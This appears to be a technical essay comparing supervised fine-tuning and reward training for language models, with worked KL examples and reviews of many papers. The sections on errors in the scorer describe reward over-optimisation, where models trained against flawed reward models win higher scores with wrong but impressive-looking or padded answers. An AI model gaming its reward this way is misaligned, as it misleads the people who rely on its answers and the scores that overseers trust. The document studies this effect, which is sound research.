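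Some researchers deliberately divide by length. *TAB-PO* (2026), a method for training models on preferences between answers, does this for tasks such as extracting records from text, where one dataset has answers of 35 to 1,140 tokens. The paper argues that long answers otherwise contribute more to the gradient and bias the model towards length. In SFT with summed losses, that larger contribution doesn't change the minimum. A 200-token answer contributes more token gradients than a 20-token one, but they all belong to a single log-probability, which is weighted by p(y). Length can still matter before training reaches the minimum, or if the model can't reach it. Dividing by length also gives each token in a shorter answer more weight. In Lambert's reinforcement learning example, averaging within each answer gives every token a gradient of 0.25 in the shorter answer and 0.14 in the longer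 one.

### A model that can't link its tokens

All of this assumes that the model can produce the distribution at the minimum. When it can't, it can make mistakes that no demonstrator made. Suppose a prompt asks for a capital city and its country. Half of the demonstrators answer "Paris, France" and half answer "Rome, Italy". The model writes two tokens, one for the city and one for the country, but it chooses each without regard to the other. If it gives Paris the probability u and France the probability v, its cross-entropy is

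−½ log(uv) − ½ log((1 − u)(1 − v))

The cross-entropy is lowest at u = v = ½, where the model gives each of the four pairs a probability of 25 percent. Two of them, "Paris, Italy" and "Rome, France", never occur in the demonstrations, so half of the model's answers are wrong even though every demonstration is correct. Setting u and v to 0.9 would make 82 percent of the answers correct, but it would raise the cross-entropy from 1.39 to 2.41 because "Rome, Italy" would have a probability of only 1 percent.

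*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule for a model that chooses its tokens independently. Its forward KL is the total correlation, which measures how strongly the tokens depend on one another in the target, plus the sum of the KL divergences for the separate tokens. Training can bring only the second term to zero, by matching how often each token occurs in each position. In the example, the total correlation is log 2, or 0.69, and training cannot reduce it.

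Reverse KL has a different minimum because the divergence is infinite if the model gives any probability to a mixed pair. A model that chooses its tokens independently can avoid mixed pairs only by always producing the same valid pair.

| Answer | Demonstrators | Minimum of forward KL | Minimum of reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, France | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Rome, Italy | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Paris, Italy | 0 | 25% | 0 |
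| Rome, France | 0 | 25% | 0 |

Always answering "Rome, Italy" would do equally well under reverse KL. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that when a target's modes don't overlap, choosing a single mode gives a reverse KL of minus the logarithm of that mode's share. Here that is 0.69 for either pair. If 60 percent of demonstrators chose Paris, the reverse KL would be 0.51 for Paris and 0.92 for Rome, so always answering "Paris, France" would minimise it. Minimising forward KL would instead make 48 percent of the answers mixed pairs.

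A softmax model can approach the reverse KL solution but never reach it, because it always leaves some probability on the mixed pairs. The contrast still holds if the target gives every pair some probability, as *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) assumes when it derives the gradient of reverse KL. Suppose the target gives each mixed pair 1 percent and each valid pair 49 percent. A model that always gives one valid pair then has a reverse KL of 0.71, compared with 1.27 for a model that spreads its probability evenly over all four pairs.

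Some real models do choose tokens independently. Diffusion language models start from a text with blanks and can fill in several at once. *ParallelBench* (2025) gives the example of a model that produces "New City" when the sensible options are "New York" and "Mexico City". An invalid mixture can even be the most probable answer. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with "Harry Wars". Suppose the right distribution is 40 percent "Harry Potter", 30 percent "Star Wars" and 30 percent "Clone Wars". The most common first word is then "Harry" and the most common second word is "Wars". If the model chooses the two words independently, "Harry Wars" has a probability of 24 percent, "Star Wars" 18 percent and "Harry Potter" 16 percent.

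*Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) argues that a larger network wouldn't solve this, because the problem is the form of the output. These models therefore have to fill in only a few nearly independent tokens at a time, which loses much of the speed that parallel generation was expected to bring.

Most language models condition each token on those before it. Such a model can give Paris and Rome 50 percent each, then follow Paris with France and Rome with Italy. This matches the demonstrators exactly, so forward and reverse KL are both zero. If the model has only partly learned the link between city and country, and gives the matching country with probability c, its forward KL is −log c and a fraction 1 − c of its answers pair a city with the wrong country. With no link, c is 0.5 and the forward KL is 0.69. When c is 0.99, the forward KL is 0.01 and one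 answer in 100 is mismatched. Training lowers the loss by strengthening the link, and the form of the output does not force the model to keep making these mistakes.

The failure can still occur wherever the network can't infer what the prompt and earlier tokens imply. For example, a model that has learned to answer with the name of a city, but can't tell several small countries apart, minimises its loss by spreading its probability over all their capitals. Most of its answers about any one of those countries would then be wrong, even if every demonstration was right. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) warns of such overly wide distributions in models with limited capacity.

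## The view that reward should replace imitation

A model that perfectly matches its demonstrators also reproduces their errors. Some researchers conclude that developers should not aim for a match at all, and should use demonstrations only to prepare a model for reward training.

### Three complaints about maximum likelihood

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an OpenAI paper on models that summarise text, makes this case with three objections to training a model to maximise the probability of demonstrations.

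Maximum likelihood treats serious and trivial errors alike. Suppose a demonstrated summary contains the words "two dogs escaped". If the model splits its probability evenly between "two" and "three", its loss on that token is 0.69. The loss is the same if it splits evenly between "escaped" and "fled", although only the first split risks a false statement.

Maximum likelihood also trains a model to put probability on every demonstration, including the bad ones. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) repeats both complaints.

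Finally, quality can fall when the model has to continue its own text. A score for the model's own complete answer reflects any early mistake and everything that followed from it.

### The Reddit summarisation study

Stiennon and colleagues tested the alternative on posts from Reddit, where people often end a long post with their own summary. They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and fine-tuned language models to reproduce the summaries, as supervised baselines.

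The researchers then hired people to choose the better of two summaries of the same post, and collected 64,832 such comparisons. They trained a reward model to predict the choices. It gives each summary a score r, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the first:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

With a gap of 0.5, for example, the odds are about 1.6 to 1. Reinforcement learning then started from a supervised model, which also served as the reference model for a KL penalty of strength β = 0.05.

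The main measure was how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the poster had written. Summaries sampled from a perfect imitator would be preferred 50 percent of the time, because they would come from the same distribution as the posters' summaries. A supervised model with 13 billion parameters reached 43 percent, while a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, reached 61 percent. The feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters scored higher, and its score was still about 65 percent after a correction for length. When people rated summaries from 1 to 7, they gave this model's summaries the top score 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the supervised model of the same size and 23 percent for the posters.

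The study also tested whether probability is a guide to quality by measuring how often people preferred the summary to which the supervised model gave the higher probability. They did so 54 percent of the time for pairs written by the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model. For pairs written by the feedback model, the figure was 47 percent, slightly worse than chance, while the reward model agreed with people 62 percent of the time. Length partly explains why probability predicted preferences so poorly. The supervised model gave the shorter summary the higher probability in about 70 percent of the feedback model's pairs, whereas people slightly preferred the longer one.

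The case against imitation is even clearer for news articles. People rated the first three sentences of an article at 6.23 out of 7 on average, and the summaries in a standard dataset at only 5.54. The opening sentences still scored slightly higher, 5.68 to 5.54, after the researchers corrected for their greater length. The researchers then read 20 summaries that had scored far below the opening sentences. Thirteen left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article, probably because news sites had written them as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. A model that imitated this dataset perfectly would add unsupported facts and do no better than a program that copies the opening.

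The gap between 61 and 43 percent has at least three possible causes, and the study can't separate them.

- The objective changed from imitation to reward.
- The feedback models had the benefit of thousands of hours of paid human judgement. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own purposes. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair comparison would need a similar amount of labour spent on good demonstrations, which they could not afford.
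- The feedback models wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounts for about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised learning.

The result therefore shows that the whole procedure beat SFT trained on the available demonstrations, but not how SFT would have done if it had been trained on summaries written by the people who judged the outputs.

### Later comparisons

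*No Labels, No Problem* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the training method. It trained Qwen3-8B to write programs that answer questions about images, and used an automatic verifier to score the programs. One version learned from the scores by reinforcement learning. The other learned by SFT on outputs from that training that scored at least 0.7. The table gives the accuracy of both versions on three benchmarks.

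| Benchmark | SFT on high-scoring outputs | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Omni3D-Bench | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| RoboSpatial | 64.5% | 69.5% |
| CountBenchQA | 74.5% | 75.9% |

Both versions used the same verifier, so extra human labels can't explain these gaps. But only reward training had access to the low-scoring outputs. Every demonstration had already passed a filter, so the experiment provides little evidence about SFT on flawed human answers.

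*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that neither supervised fine-tuning (SFT) nor reinforcement learning was better overall in a controlled comparison on mathematical reasoning with images. SFT on 2,000 examples matched reinforcement learning on 20,000. SFT did better with weaker models, while reinforcement learning gained more from larger models and richer data.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), nevertheless reports that models trained only with SFT are widely observed to do worse than those that then receive reward training. It gives two reasons for using both. Reward training lets a model find good answers that go beyond the demonstrations, and preferences usually cost less to collect than demonstrations. People can often judge an answer they couldn't have written.

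### When one correct answer is enough

None of these experiments settles whether maximum likelihood is wrong in principle or only suffers from bad demonstrations. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) mainly study the case where every demonstration is correct, so bad demonstrations can't explain any failure there.

A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation, but a user needs only one. Joshi and colleagues therefore judge a model by its value, the average reward of its answers. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is the model's accuracy. The model doesn't need to match the proportions in which a particular expert chooses among correct solutions, and those proportions may be impossible to learn. If there are infinitely many questions and every answer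 to them is correct, any model has perfect accuracy without training, yet no number of demonstrations is enough to learn how the expert would choose on questions that weren't demonstrated.

A small case shows how maximum likelihood can fail. Suppose a prompt has 20 possible answers and there are two theories about which ones are correct:

- Theory A accepts answers 1 to 11.
- Theory B accepts answer 1 and answers 12 to 20.

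Theory A is true, and the demonstrator always gives answer 1, which is correct under both theories. The developer can choose between only two models. Model A spreads its probability evenly over theory A's eleven answers, and model B spreads its probability evenly over theory B's ten. The demonstrated answer has a probability of 1/11 under model A and 1/10 under model B, so the forward KL is log 11 ≈ 2.40 for model A and log 10 ≈ 2.30 for model B. Maximum likelihood therefore selects model B, which is wrong 90 percent of the time, over model A, which is always right, however many demonstrations there are.

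Joshi and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any accuracy above zero. With 2,000 possible answers, the selected model could be right once in 1,000 attempts.

The failure requires a pair of models that can't represent the demonstrator. A flexible model would learn to give answer 1 every time and would never be wrong. A second theorem removes this restriction and allows any distribution over the answers that one of the theories accepts. Suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1, only 0 is ever correct, and a rival theory accepts both. All the demonstrations are 0. On the prompts in the dataset, maximum likelihood makes the model answer 0. On any other prompt, a model that answers 1 has the same likelihood as one that answers 0, so maximum likelihood gives no reason to prefer either. But the theorem shows only that some of the best-fitting models fail. A network that generalises from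 the prompts it has seen would probably answer 0 on new ones too.

The alternative that Joshi and colleagues propose keeps a weight on each theory of what is correct. It works as follows:

1. Give every theory a weight of 1.
2. For each new prompt, choose the answer whose supporting theories have the largest total weight.
3. Look at the demonstration, and discard every theory that counts it as wrong.
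4. Double the weight of each remaining theory that would have rejected the answer chosen in step 2.

The total weight never rises, because the chosen answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the weight added in step 4 can't exceed the weight removed in step 3. The true theory's weight starts at 1 and doubles with each real mistake, but it can't exceed the total, which starts at N if there are N theories. The learner can therefore make at most log₂ N mistakes, which is 19 for a million theories. In the 20-answer case, both theories support answer 1 and only one supports each other answer, so the learner is right from the first prompt.

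This learner sees only demonstrations and never receives a reward, so its success is an argument against maximum likelihood but not direct evidence for training on human feedback. It is also guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the demonstrator. If demonstrators are right 85 percent of the time, the learner is guaranteed about 85 percent accuracy, which a perfect imitator also achieves.

Maximum likelihood has a guarantee of its own. Suppose the demonstrator is one of N known models, and the developer has m demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues, building on earlier work, show that with probability at least 1 − δ the best-fitting model's value falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

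6 log(2N/δ) / m

if the demonstrator always gives the best possible answer, and by at most the square root of this if not. With 1,000 candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.6 percentage points for a perfect demonstrator and 8 points for any other. The guarantee holds for every reward between 0 and 1, because a model whose distribution is close to the demonstrator's must earn a similar average under any such scoring.

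The two sides therefore disagree about whether it is easier to describe in advance how demonstrators write or what makes an answer correct. Joshi and colleagues argue that correctness is easier, since describing particular students' habits takes far more detail than writing a marking scheme. They prove that theirs is the weaker assumption when the demonstrator is perfect. Neither bound is very informative for a real network, though. If every setting of 7 billion 32-bit parameters counts as a candidate, the bound for maximum likelihood guarantees nothing until there are over 900 billion demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues' bound grows in the same way with the size of the reward model, and their method would need a separate weight for every setting, which is too many to store.

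### Copying a better-informed person

Correct demonstrations can also produce wrong answers because the demonstrator often has information that the model lacks. Suppose a company runs 20 museums, each with a different closing time, and visitors to all of them ask equally often, "When do you close today?" The staff can see which museum a visitor means, but the dataset records only the question. The staff always give the right time and never ask, "Which museum?"

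At the minimum of the loss, the model states each of the 20 times in 5 percent of its answers. It matches p exactly, so the forward KL is zero, yet it is wrong 95 percent of the time and never asks for the missing detail. Write h for the hidden fact, in this case the museum. Then

p(y|x) = Σ P(h|x) p(y|x, h)

where the sum runs over the possible values of h. Sampling from this distribution amounts to picking a museum at random and then answering as confidently as someone who knew it was the right one.

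Gaps in the model's knowledge have a similar effect. Suppose experts say "I don't know" to 5 percent of questions, and a model knows the answers to only 60 percent. If it copies the experts' rate, it will answer 95 percent of the questions and will be guessing on at least 35 percent. A model that knows more than its demonstrators will instead learn to say "I don't know" to questions it could answer. Similarly, a model that is bad at mental arithmetic should use a calculator far more often than a demonstrator who is good at it.

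A reward can reflect how likely the model's own answer is to be right. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and a question or an admission of ignorance 0, a guess with probability q of being right scores 2q − 1 on average. Guessing is then the better choice only when q is above one half. In the museum example, where q is 0.05, a guess scores −0.9 on average and a question scores 0. This advantage of reward training depends on the penalty for errors. If a wrong answer also scored 0, a guess would score 0.05 on average, and reward training would teach the model to guess.

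### The target of reward training

With its KL penalty, reward training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* shows that this is a reverse KL in disguise.

1. Write out the penalty. Like the reward, it is an average over the model's own answers, so the two combine:

   J(π) = Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log π(y|x) + β log π_ref(y|x)]

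2. Replace r with β log e^(r/β), which is the same number, and collect the logarithms:

   J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) [log π(y|x) − log(π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β))]

3. The products π_ref e^(r/β) don't add up to 1. Divide them by their sum, Z, to obtain a distribution:

   π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

4. Put π* into the second formula. The division by Z contributes a separate term:

   J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z

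Z depends on the reference model and the reward, but not on the model being trained, so maximising J is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from π to π*. The optimum is π = π*.

Unlike p, this target is built from a reference model and a scorer, both of which developers can evaluate on any answer. They don't need to know Z, since it is only a constant. They can't easily sample from π*, so they train the model on its own samples.

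Suppose SFT has produced the 60/25/15 model, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 0.5, we multiply each correct answer's probability by e² ≈ 7.39 before dividing by Z. The table gives the target for several values of β.

| β | Correct and brief | Correct but verbose | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 27.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 68.9% | 28.7% | 2.3% |
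| 0.2 | 70.5% | 29.4% | 0.1% |

Brief and verbose answers keep their ratio of 60 to 25 throughout because they have the same reward. Reward training shifts probability between two answers only if their rewards differ, so a developer who wants short answers has to include length in the reward.

Some errors remain because removing the last of them would raise the penalty by more than the average reward. At β = 0.5, the target's objective is 0.931, compared with 0.919 for a model with no errors. Further SFT on the original demonstrations would bring back the errors that were removed, because the target's cross-entropy on those demonstrations is 1.099, above the minimum of 0.938.

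The reference model matters as much as the reward. Suppose that in the museum example, the model asks "Which museum?" in 1 percent of its answers after SFT. With an average reward of −0.9 for a guess and 0 for the question, the target raises the share of questions to only 6 percent at β = 0.5, but to 99 percent at β = 0.1. The KL penalty applies to an admission of ignorance as it does to any other departure from the reference model, so a β high enough to prevent bad changes can also prevent this good one.

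The target multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer that the model never gives stays at zero, and a very rare one may never be sampled in training. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 percent, the target at β = 0.1 gives it 96 percent. But the chance that it appears at least once in 64 samples is only 6 percent, and it can't be rewarded unless it appears. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* cites evidence that SFT is much more effective when the model seldom produces the right answer. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports better results for SFT with weaker models, which fits this explanation. Reward can therefore replace imitation more easily as the final goal than as a source of answers.

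The formula for π* also allows training on preferences without a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z

The term with Z is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels from the difference in their rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes this difference into the formula for predicting people's choices, then adjusts the language model itself to make the observed choices probable. *RLTHF* (2025) applied DPO to human preferences on the Reddit summaries and on a set of conversations. With another language model as judge, the resulting models won 55.7 percent of comparisons with SFT models on the summaries and 60.2 percent on the conversations. As in the original study, the DPO models had learned from preferences that were not used to train the SFT models.

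Training on preferences can also treat serious and trivial errors alike. Amini and colleagues point out that DPO uses only the order of two answers, so it treats a slightly worse answer the same as a toxic one. Their version requires a wider gap between the two answers when they differ more in quality.

### Errors in the scorer

A reward model also learns by imitation. Its training minimises cross-entropy on people's choices, so if 60 percent of people prefer one summary to another, its loss is lowest when it predicts that 60/40 split. Reward training then uses the gap between the two summaries' scores, which here is log(60/40) = 0.41. At β = 0.05, the strength used in the Reddit study, the target multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred summary by about 3,300.

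Reward training turns a modest agreement among people into a nearly certain choice by the model, whereas imitation would reproduce the minority's choice about as often as people made it. This is useful if the majority is right, but if the majority merely likes longer summaries, reward training amplifies that taste just as strongly. It also reduces the variety of the model's answers.

Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model was biased towards longer summaries. They asked people to improve existing summaries, then checked how often other people and the reward model rated the improved version higher. When the edit had made a summary longer, both did so 89 percent of the time. When the edit had made it shorter, people did so 76 percent of the time and the largest reward model only 66 percent. The smaller reward model also usually gave a higher score to a summary with "What should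 I do?" added at the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The larger one mostly avoided this mistake, but in 42 percent of cases it scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once.

A small scoring error can do great damage if training optimizes the score strongly enough. Suppose the scorer gives 1 to correct answers, 0 to most wrong answers, and 1.2 to wrong answers that look impressive. Of the reference model's answers, 85 percent are correct, 10 percent are wrong and score 0, and 5 percent are wrong but score 1.2. The table shows how the target changes as the penalty weakens.

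| β | Average score | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.91 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.97 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 1.03 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 30% |
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 76% |

The score keeps rising as β decreases, but accuracy improves only at first. At β = 0.1, where the museum model finally learned to ask its question, this model is wrong twice as often as it was before reward training.

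Stiennon and colleagues observed the same pattern in practice. They trained models against an earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked people to compare the results with the posters' summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. They saw similar over-optimisation with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level, so the reward model was still the better measure to optimise.

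Newer methods still have this problem. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reward kept rising during reinforcement learning while accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell, with both 5,000 and 10,000 training examples. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline, so reward training needs a separate test of quality to show when to stop.

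## The view that the loss is sound and the data should change

Reward training removes demonstrators' mistakes by changing the model's objective, but a developer can also keep cross-entropy and change the demonstrations. On this view, the loss worked correctly in the 60/25/15 example. The model gives wrong answers 15 percent of the time because 15 percent of its demonstrations are wrong, so the developer should discard bad demonstrations, give good ones more weight or write better ones.

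### How weights change the target

Suppose a developer multiplies the loss on each demonstration by a weight F(x, y), which is zero or positive. A weight of 0 discards the demonstration, and a weight of 2 has the same effect as including it twice. The expected loss on one prompt is then

L = −Σ p(y|x) F(x, y) log π(y|x)

The products of p and F usually don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), gives a distribution:

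q(y|x) = p(y|x) F(x, y) / Z(x)

Replacing pF with Zq in the loss, and splitting the cross-entropy into entropy and KL as before, gives

L = −Z(x) Σ q(y|x) log π(y|x) = Z(x) [H(q) + KL(q‖π)]

The model appears only in the KL term, so the minimum is at π = q. Weighted SFT therefore still minimises a forward KL, but towards q instead of p. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) proves this for answers sampled from a reference model, and the same steps work for any source of answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) derives the identity with rewards as the weights and treats ordinary SFT as the case where every reward is 1. Dividing each answer's loss by its length is also weighted SFT, with F = 1/ℓ(y).

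The factor Z(x) changes how much each prompt counts. If demonstrators answer one question correctly 85 percent of the time and another 5 percent of the time, keeping only correct answers gives the first question 17 times the weight of the second. This doesn't affect a model that can match q on every prompt, but a more limited model will fit the hard questions worse to fit the easy ones better. For its fine-tuning data, *Learning What to Imitate* sampled eight answers to each question and kept one, chosen at random from the correct answers if there were any and from the wrong ones if not. Every question then counts equally, but the model trains on wrong answers to the hardest questions.

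### Filters, reward weights and the best of n

Rejection sampling, the simplest choice of F, keeps only the answers that pass a checker. With a perfect checker, the 60/25/15 split becomes 71/29/0. If the checker also passes a tenth of the wrong answers, wrong answers still make up 1.7 percent of the target.

The odds of a wrong answer after filtering are

(odds before filtering) × (pass rate of wrong answers) / (pass rate of correct answers)

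A checker that also rejects half of the correct answers at random doubles these odds, which leaves 3.4 percent wrong. The result depends just as much on the demonstrators, and filtering works worst where they make the most mistakes. If 90 percent of their answers to a hard question are wrong, a checker that passes every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones leaves 47 percent wrong.

A developer with graded scores can weight each answer by e^(r/β). If the answers come from the reference model, q then equals π*, the target of reward training with a KL penalty. Fine-tuning on the weighted answers minimizes the forward KL divergence to this target, while reward training minimizes the reverse. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* points out that SFT on filtered answers can have the same relation to reward training. A perfect filter corresponds to the limit β → 0, and the checker that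 passes a tenth of the wrong answers corresponds to β = 0.43.

In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer's weight now depends on the answers it competes with, so F is an average over them. Suppose a share w of the answers is wrong, and a checker gives every wrong answer 0 and every correct answer 1. A wrong answer is kept only if all n are wrong, which happens with probability wⁿ. Wrong answers therefore have weight wⁿ⁻¹, and correct ones have weight (1 − wⁿ)/(1 − w). Because exactly one answer is kept per prompt, Z(x) is 1 and hard prompts keep their full weight.

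| Method | Weight if correct | Weight if wrong | Correct and brief | Correct but verbose | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 1 | 1 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Perfect checker | 1 | 0 | 70.6% | 29.4% | 0 |
| Checker that passes a tenth of wrong answers | 1 | 0.1 | 69.4% | 28.9% | 1.7% |
| Reward weighting, β = 0.5 | 7.39 | 1 | 68.9% | 28.7% | 2.3% |
| Best of three | 1.17 | 0.02 | 70.4% | 29.3% | 0.3% |

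As in reward training, the ratio of brief to verbose answers stays the same unless F also depends on length. If F removes all incorrect answers and four-fifths of the correct verbose ones, the target becomes 92/8/0.

### Filtered SFT as reinforcement learning

The line between changing the data and optimising a reward is less sharp than it first appears. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe SFT on filtered data as maximising a lower bound on the objective of reinforcement learning. A short derivation uses t ≥ 1 + log t, the same fact about logarithms that proves Gibbs' inequality. Let R(y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and put t = π(y)/p(y). Then

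Σ π(y) R(y) ≥ Σ p(y) R(y) [1 + log π(y) − log p(y)]

The left side is the model's accuracy. On the right, only log π(y) depends on the model, so raising the right side is the same as lowering the cross-entropy on the correct demonstrations.

The bound is exact when π = p and loosens as the model moves away from the demonstrators. At the filtered target of 71/29/0, accuracy is 1 and the bound is 0.99. If only 5 percent of the demonstrations had been correct, the bound at the filtered target would be 0.20, but the loss would still be lowest at a distribution with perfect accuracy. A loose bound matters mainly for a model that can't reach that distribution, since lowering its loss may raise its accuracy only slightly.

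Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to demonstrations that have become more likely under the model. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the weight as the model's probability divided by a reference model's, kept between 0.2 and 1.8. Qin and Springenberg report 66.7 percent on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, while *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports 17.6 percent from its own run of the method. Scores depend heavily on the base model and training data, so neither figure shows how much the weighting adds. The probability ratios can also vary wildly when the two distributions differ a lot, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tries to reduce this variation by tying the weights to the base model.

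### Weighting single tokens

Other methods weight each token by how probable the model already finds it. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start by rewriting the SFT gradient for a demonstrated answer y* as an average over the model's own answers:

gradient = −Σ π(y|x) × [1(y = y*) / π(y|x)] × gradient of log π(y|x)

Here 1(y = y*) is 1 if the answer matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise. This looks like reinforcement learning with a reward for exact copying, except that the reward is divided by π. Wu and colleagues argue that this division makes updates on improbable answers too large. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token and treats the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient.

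The division by π cancels the π at the front of the sum, so the gradient for the demonstrated token's logit never exceeds 1 in size, as the table shows. DFT still changes which tokens have the most influence.

| Model's probability for the demonstrated token | Size of SFT gradient | Size of DFT gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
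| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

SFT makes its largest changes at demonstrated tokens to which the model gives a low probability, while DFT changes little at those tokens and most at tokens with an intermediate probability.

DFT also does more than change the data. The lemma assumes fixed weights, but DFT's weights change with the model, so the target moves during training. Suppose a model has learned to write 6 as the second digit of 7 × 8 in 80 percent of its answers and 4 in the other 20 percent, matching the demonstrators. Weighting the demonstrators' frequencies by the model's probabilities gives a target in the ratio 0.8 × 0.8 to 0.2 × 0.2, or about 94/6. Once the model reaches 94/6, the target becomes 98/2, and so on towards 100/0. DFT in effect maximises the average probability of the demonstrated tokens rather than their average log-probability, and the average probability is highest when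 the most common token gets all of it. This removes the minority's error without a checker, but it would also remove a correct answer if most demonstrators were wrong.

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
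| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

On AIME 2024, SFT reduced the largest Qwen model's accuracy from 6.7 to 2.5 percent, while DFT raised it to 8.6 percent. Some of DFT's advantage may arise because the researchers sampled answers from the models' unmodified probabilities, which favours a method that concentrates probability on likely tokens. The gap might narrow if every model gave only its most probable answer.

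Ignoring improbable tokens makes sense only if the model is already strong in the subject. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared cross-entropy with several losses that give such tokens less weight, using eight base models and 27 benchmarks. These losses, including −π (which has the same gradient as DFT) and the more extreme −π¹⁰, consistently did better than cross-entropy when the model was strong in the subject. Cross-entropy did better when the model was weak, and no loss was best for models of intermediate strength. A token that a strong model finds improbable may be an error or an arbitrary choice of words, but a weak model assigns low probability to most of what it needs to learn.

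*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite weighting. It multiplies the loss by one minus the model's current chance of success on the prompt, so examples the model has mastered count less. All answers to a prompt share this weight, so it cancels when we compute q. The target for each prompt therefore stays the same, and only the relative importance of the prompts changes. Ordinary SFT already partly reduces the influence of mastered examples, since the gradient on a token with 99 percent probability is close to zero.

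### Mixing a teacher's answers with the student's

When another model writes the demonstrations, a developer can also change the target before generating any text. *Learning What to Imitate* does this to avoid the confident conflicts that arise when a student model learns from a teacher's solutions. At each token, its method mixes the two models' distributions. The simpler version takes a weighted average:

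q = (1 − α) π + α π_teacher

The other version takes a geometric average, which favours tokens that both models consider likely:

q = π^(1−α) × π_teacher^α / Z

The mixing weight α depends on the student's entropy over its most probable tokens, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When this entropy is low, α is near 0 and the target stays close to what the student would have generated. As the entropy rises, α moves toward 1 and the teacher has more influence.

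This reduces large updates. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.1 percent, the teacher gives it 90 percent, and a single alternative has the rest. Imitating the teacher then produces a gradient of magnitude 0.90 for that token's logit. With α = 0.1, the ordinary average reduces this to 0.09 and the geometric average to 0.0015. Because the student uses the same parameters for many other tokens, a large change made to fit one line break or formatting symbol can damage unrelated abilities.

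The paper tested the mixtures with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-8B as the teacher. One set of experiments used ordinary SFT on complete solutions to math problems, sampled from the mixture. The table compares solutions from the geometric mixture with those from the student alone and the teacher alone. IFEval, which was not used in training, measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Measure | Student's solutions | Teacher's solutions | Geometric mixture |
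|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, average accuracy | 11.1% | 8.7% | 11.5% |
| AIME 2024, at least one correct answer in 64 | 41.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| MATH500, average accuracy | 70.6% | 69.4% | 70.9% |
| IFEval | 41.7% | 38.8% | 42.0% |

The mixture matched or slightly exceeded the better of the two sources on each measure. Its lead in average accuracy over the student's own solutions was within the variation between repeated runs, so its gains over the teacher's solutions were clearer.

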